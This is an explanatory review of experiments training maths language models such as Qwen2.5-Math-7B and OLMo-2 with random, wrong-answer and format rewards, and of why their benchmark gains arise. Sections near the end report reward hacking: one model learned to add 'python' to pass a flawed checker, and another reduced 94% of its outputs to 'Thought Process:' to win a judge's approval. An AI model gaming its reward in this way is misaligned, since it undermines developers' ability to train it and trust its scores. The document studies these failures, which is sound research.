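Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with different rewards. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of the 500 advanced problems in MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
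| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer reward used only training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. The paper suggests two reasons why this helped. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reward reinforces reasoning that is mostly correct. An answer also has to be complete and readable to match the rewarded one, so the reward works partly like the format reward. Of these rewards, only the coin toss has a formula, a best solution and a value that are all independent of truth.

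Random rewards with probabilities from 0.1% to 70% all raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, accuracy did not change.

Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under the same random, format and wrong-answer rewards, and OLMo improved substantially only with correct ones. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, so the pattern doesn't strictly follow model family. The gains also depend on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult school competition, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 edition, written after the model's training data ends, the rewards other than correct ones changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

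### Whether training amplified a useful habit

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it and had to write the supposed output itself. It was right in 61% of the answers with code and 28% of those without. After training on random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, which accounts for nearly half of the gain.

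Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the habit directly. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score by 15 points. It lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same developer, by 19.4 points and that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. In another test, they rewarded the requested format only when the answer contained no Python, and the gain from the format reward disappeared. But the wrong-answer reward still worked under this restriction, so code can't be the only useful habit. Avoiding repetition may be another.

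The starting score was also unusually easy to raise. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt irrelevant to the task raised the model's score 19.4 points above what it got with the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores in several such papers, including this one, with official or standardised results. They argue that a model whose reasoning has improved should at least beat the original model's score with a few worked examples in the prompt. By that standard, much of the 21.4-point gain reflects a poor starting prompt more than learning.

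The evidence that clipping caused the shift is weaker. With clipping, the model's average token probability rose during training, and without it the average stayed about the same. In the main comparison, runs without clipping did not reproduce the gain over 650 steps. But when the researchers repeated these runs with other random seeds, some runs with clipping removed from the code reached high scores. A revised summary of the work says that clipping "can amplify" existing habits, and that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

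### Whether the model had memorised the test

MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5-Math, so its problems may have been in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a test of this by Wu and colleagues. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have been trained on. Correct rewards led to steady gains on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

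This is strong evidence that the model had seen much of the test, and it fits the small gains on AIME 2025. It is weaker evidence that the gains came from remembered answers, because the generated arithmetic problems are a different type of problem from those in MATH-500, as well as being new. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. When they retold a question as a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have remembered a way of solving certain questions as well as some of the answers.

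*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that random, format and incorrect rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. According to a summary by Mao and colleagues, the researchers gave the model partial questions, transplanted internal activity from one run into another, and altered individual neurons. They concluded that the middle layers retrieve memorised answers and that later layers adapt to what has been retrieved. Such interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but the findings explain gains only on particular benchmarks. The researchers tentatively attribute smaller gains on a newer benchmark to better formatting or unused ability.

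In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen and colleagues argue that neither clipping nor memory is enough to explain the gains in accuracy. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to carry a useful signal. Clipping does make a model's answers more uniform, but they find that uniformity alone doesn't raise accuracy. They also report gains on models outside the Qwen family. Their training data does not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, though this doesn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions.

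Their explanation is based on the model's existing accuracy. If seven of eight answers are right, a coin toss can reward at most one wrong answer, but if only two are right, it can reward six. Random rewards should therefore do less damage to a more accurate model. This helps explain why strong models keep their accuracy under such training, but it is less clear why they should improve, because the coin toss also withholds the reward from about half of the right answers.

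### Random rewards on newly written problems

Mao and colleagues avoided leaked tests by generating 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and keeping 200 for testing. They used OLMo-2, whose developers publish copies from many stages of its training. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and each reward depended on a fair coin flip. Each run had 500 updates.

Their most striking experiment used a copy of the model from the end of mid-training, a late phase of pretraining that includes more mathematics. They replaced each question with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and rewarded the answers at random. The model solved 20.5% of the real test problems before this training, and the 32 runs ended as follows.

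| Final accuracy | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 8 |
| 8 to 17% | 11 |
| 22 to 27% | 9 |
| 35%, 49%, 53% and 68.5% | 1 each |

A typical run got worse, with a median score of 13.5% and a mean of 17.5%. The run that reached 68.5% had been at 19% after 100 updates, and other runs improved greatly before losing the gain. With 200 test problems, the sampling error for the top score is about three points, so that model really had become better at the test. Chance determined which run improved, and the researchers could identify it only by checking answers.

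Mao and colleagues calculate that picking one of 32 finished runs conveys at most five bits about the correct answers. Even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. Rewarding a model by coin toss and then selecting the best run is therefore a learning process that depends on truth, although the reward does not.

The training prompt mattered as well.

| Training prompt | Runs | Mean | Best | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
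|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real maths questions | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Maths questions with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Questions on other subjects | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

Without the maths instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every evaluation. The instruction clearly made the runs more variable, since accuracy changed by more than 10 points, up or down, in half the runs with it and in none without it. Four runs with the instruction made large gains and none without it did, but that difference could still be luck. Qwen2.5-7B did better under the same treatment, with large gains in four of eight runs and a rise in mean accuracy from about 44% to 51%. The mean for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 25.5% to 17%, although one run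 reached 64%.

At some other stages of mid-training, random rewards on real questions raised mean accuracy. From the earliest of these copies, mean accuracy over eight runs rose from 13.5% to 40%, and four of the runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. This was the best result among twelve copies. In the worst, the mean fell by nearly 12 points. Over all 96 runs from the twelve copies, mean accuracy rose from 18.5% to about 22%. With correct rewards, most runs from these copies ended above 95%.

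### What the newer experiments rule out

These results weaken each of the earlier explanations. Memory of specific answers can't explain gains on newly generated problems, though mid-training included similar problems, so the model may well have remembered the procedure. Clipping isn't necessary for the gains, because one run with random rewards went from 16% to 85.5% accuracy in a separate set of 55 runs where no token left the range in which clipping has no effect.

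To test the argument from accuracy, Mao and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. One copy came from the end of ordinary pretraining and the other from early mid-training. Both were rewarded for the same wrong answers, so those rewards could not explain any difference between them.

| Who wrote the answers | Mean gain of the earlier copy | Mean gain of the later copy |
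|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later copy gained more from both sets of answers in an experiment that did not use clipping. But only one of the six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction, and it tested how much the copies changed, not how much they improved. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later copy has abilities it doesn't yet use reliably, and that some random updates happen to bring them out.

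Part of this unused ability may just be the ability to stop after answering. When a model answered the question and then invented another one, the scoring program could read the final number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier copy's initial score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. Training with random rewards then lowered it to between 21% and 29%. Under the same rule, the later copy started at 14.5% and rose to about 39% with training.

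The share of the model's answers that contained a marker for the final answer also fell, from 93.5% before training to about half afterwards. In another experiment, a trained model correctly worked out someone's change by subtracting the $24 spent from $84, but left out the required marker. Random updates may have weakened a habit of formatting answers at the expense of working them out, though no experiment has tested this directly.

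### When errors in a reward slow learning and when they misdirect it

Rewarding answers by coin toss is an extreme case of a faulty checker. Real checkers make more ordinary mistakes, such as treating "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. A language model acting as judge can also wrongly accept answers, even a response that consists of a single colon.

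Suppose a checker rejects a fraction n of right answers and accepts a fraction p of wrong ones, at random. A right answer then earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns p. GRPO responds to differences within a group, so the useful signal is

J = (1 − n) − p.

| Checker | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Wrong 40% of the time | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
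| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reversed | 0% | 100% | −1 |

In theory, learning slows down as J falls towards 0, stops at 0 and reverses below 0. Experiments partly support this. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if the training budget is fixed or if a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

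Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because a model can learn to cause them. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the checker made this error on only half of the answers containing the word, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another experiment, a judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

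Shao and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for using the word "python", and its performance in mathematics improved. This reward also ignored whether answers were correct, but when this model wrote code, its answer was usually right. Whether a flawed reward helps or harms therefore depends on which habits earn it and how those habits relate to correctness in the particular model. This also explains how a reward with J at or below zero can raise a score, which is impossible under the simple theory.

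Models cannot learn to exploit some systematic errors in their rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that programming tests that passed some faulty programs inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. Wrong answer keys do more harm when they match a model's own common mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that such keys reduced accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. When given several attempts at each problem, the trained models solved fewer problems than the base model.

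Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The evidence covers a narrow set of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen. If a tendency in Qwen can produce a 21-point gain from random rewards, it may also make other faulty rewards look harmless.

### Whether the gains are new true beliefs

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 most likely comes from better use of what the model had already learned, including some memory of the test. A change of prompt produces most of the gain, and little of it remains on newer questions. OLMo-2's highest scores come from a random search whose best results the researchers picked out afterwards. The selected models had really improved, but a single training run, without an answer key, would usually have made the model worse.

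A model can still form new beliefs in either case. When it begins to work out a sum correctly, it acquires a true belief about that sum, using information from the question rather than the reward. It is harder to tell whether the model could already do such sums. Even correct rewards may add less than they seem to, since *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that they change which answers a model gives without changing how it internally represents arithmetic errors. But Shao and colleagues report one sign of further learning. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code, then less as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate.

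A decisive experiment would measure the starting model much more thoroughly. Researchers would generate new problems, find the prompt that works best for the untrained model, and sample several hundred answers to each problem. They could separate the problems the model sometimes solves from those it solves no more often than by guessing. They would then train a fixed number of copies with random rewards and the same number with correct ones, and test all of them with the same prompt and several scoring rules.

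If the average copy trained on random rewards did no better than the well-prompted original, the apparent gain would come from the original prompt or from selecting lucky runs. If it improved only on problems the original sometimes solved, training would have made existing ability more reliable. Gains on problems the original never solved would be evidence of new ability, especially if they held when the researchers reworded the questions, a check Mao and colleagues also recommend. To study the lucky runs, the researchers could choose the best copy using half the problems and test it the same way on the other half.
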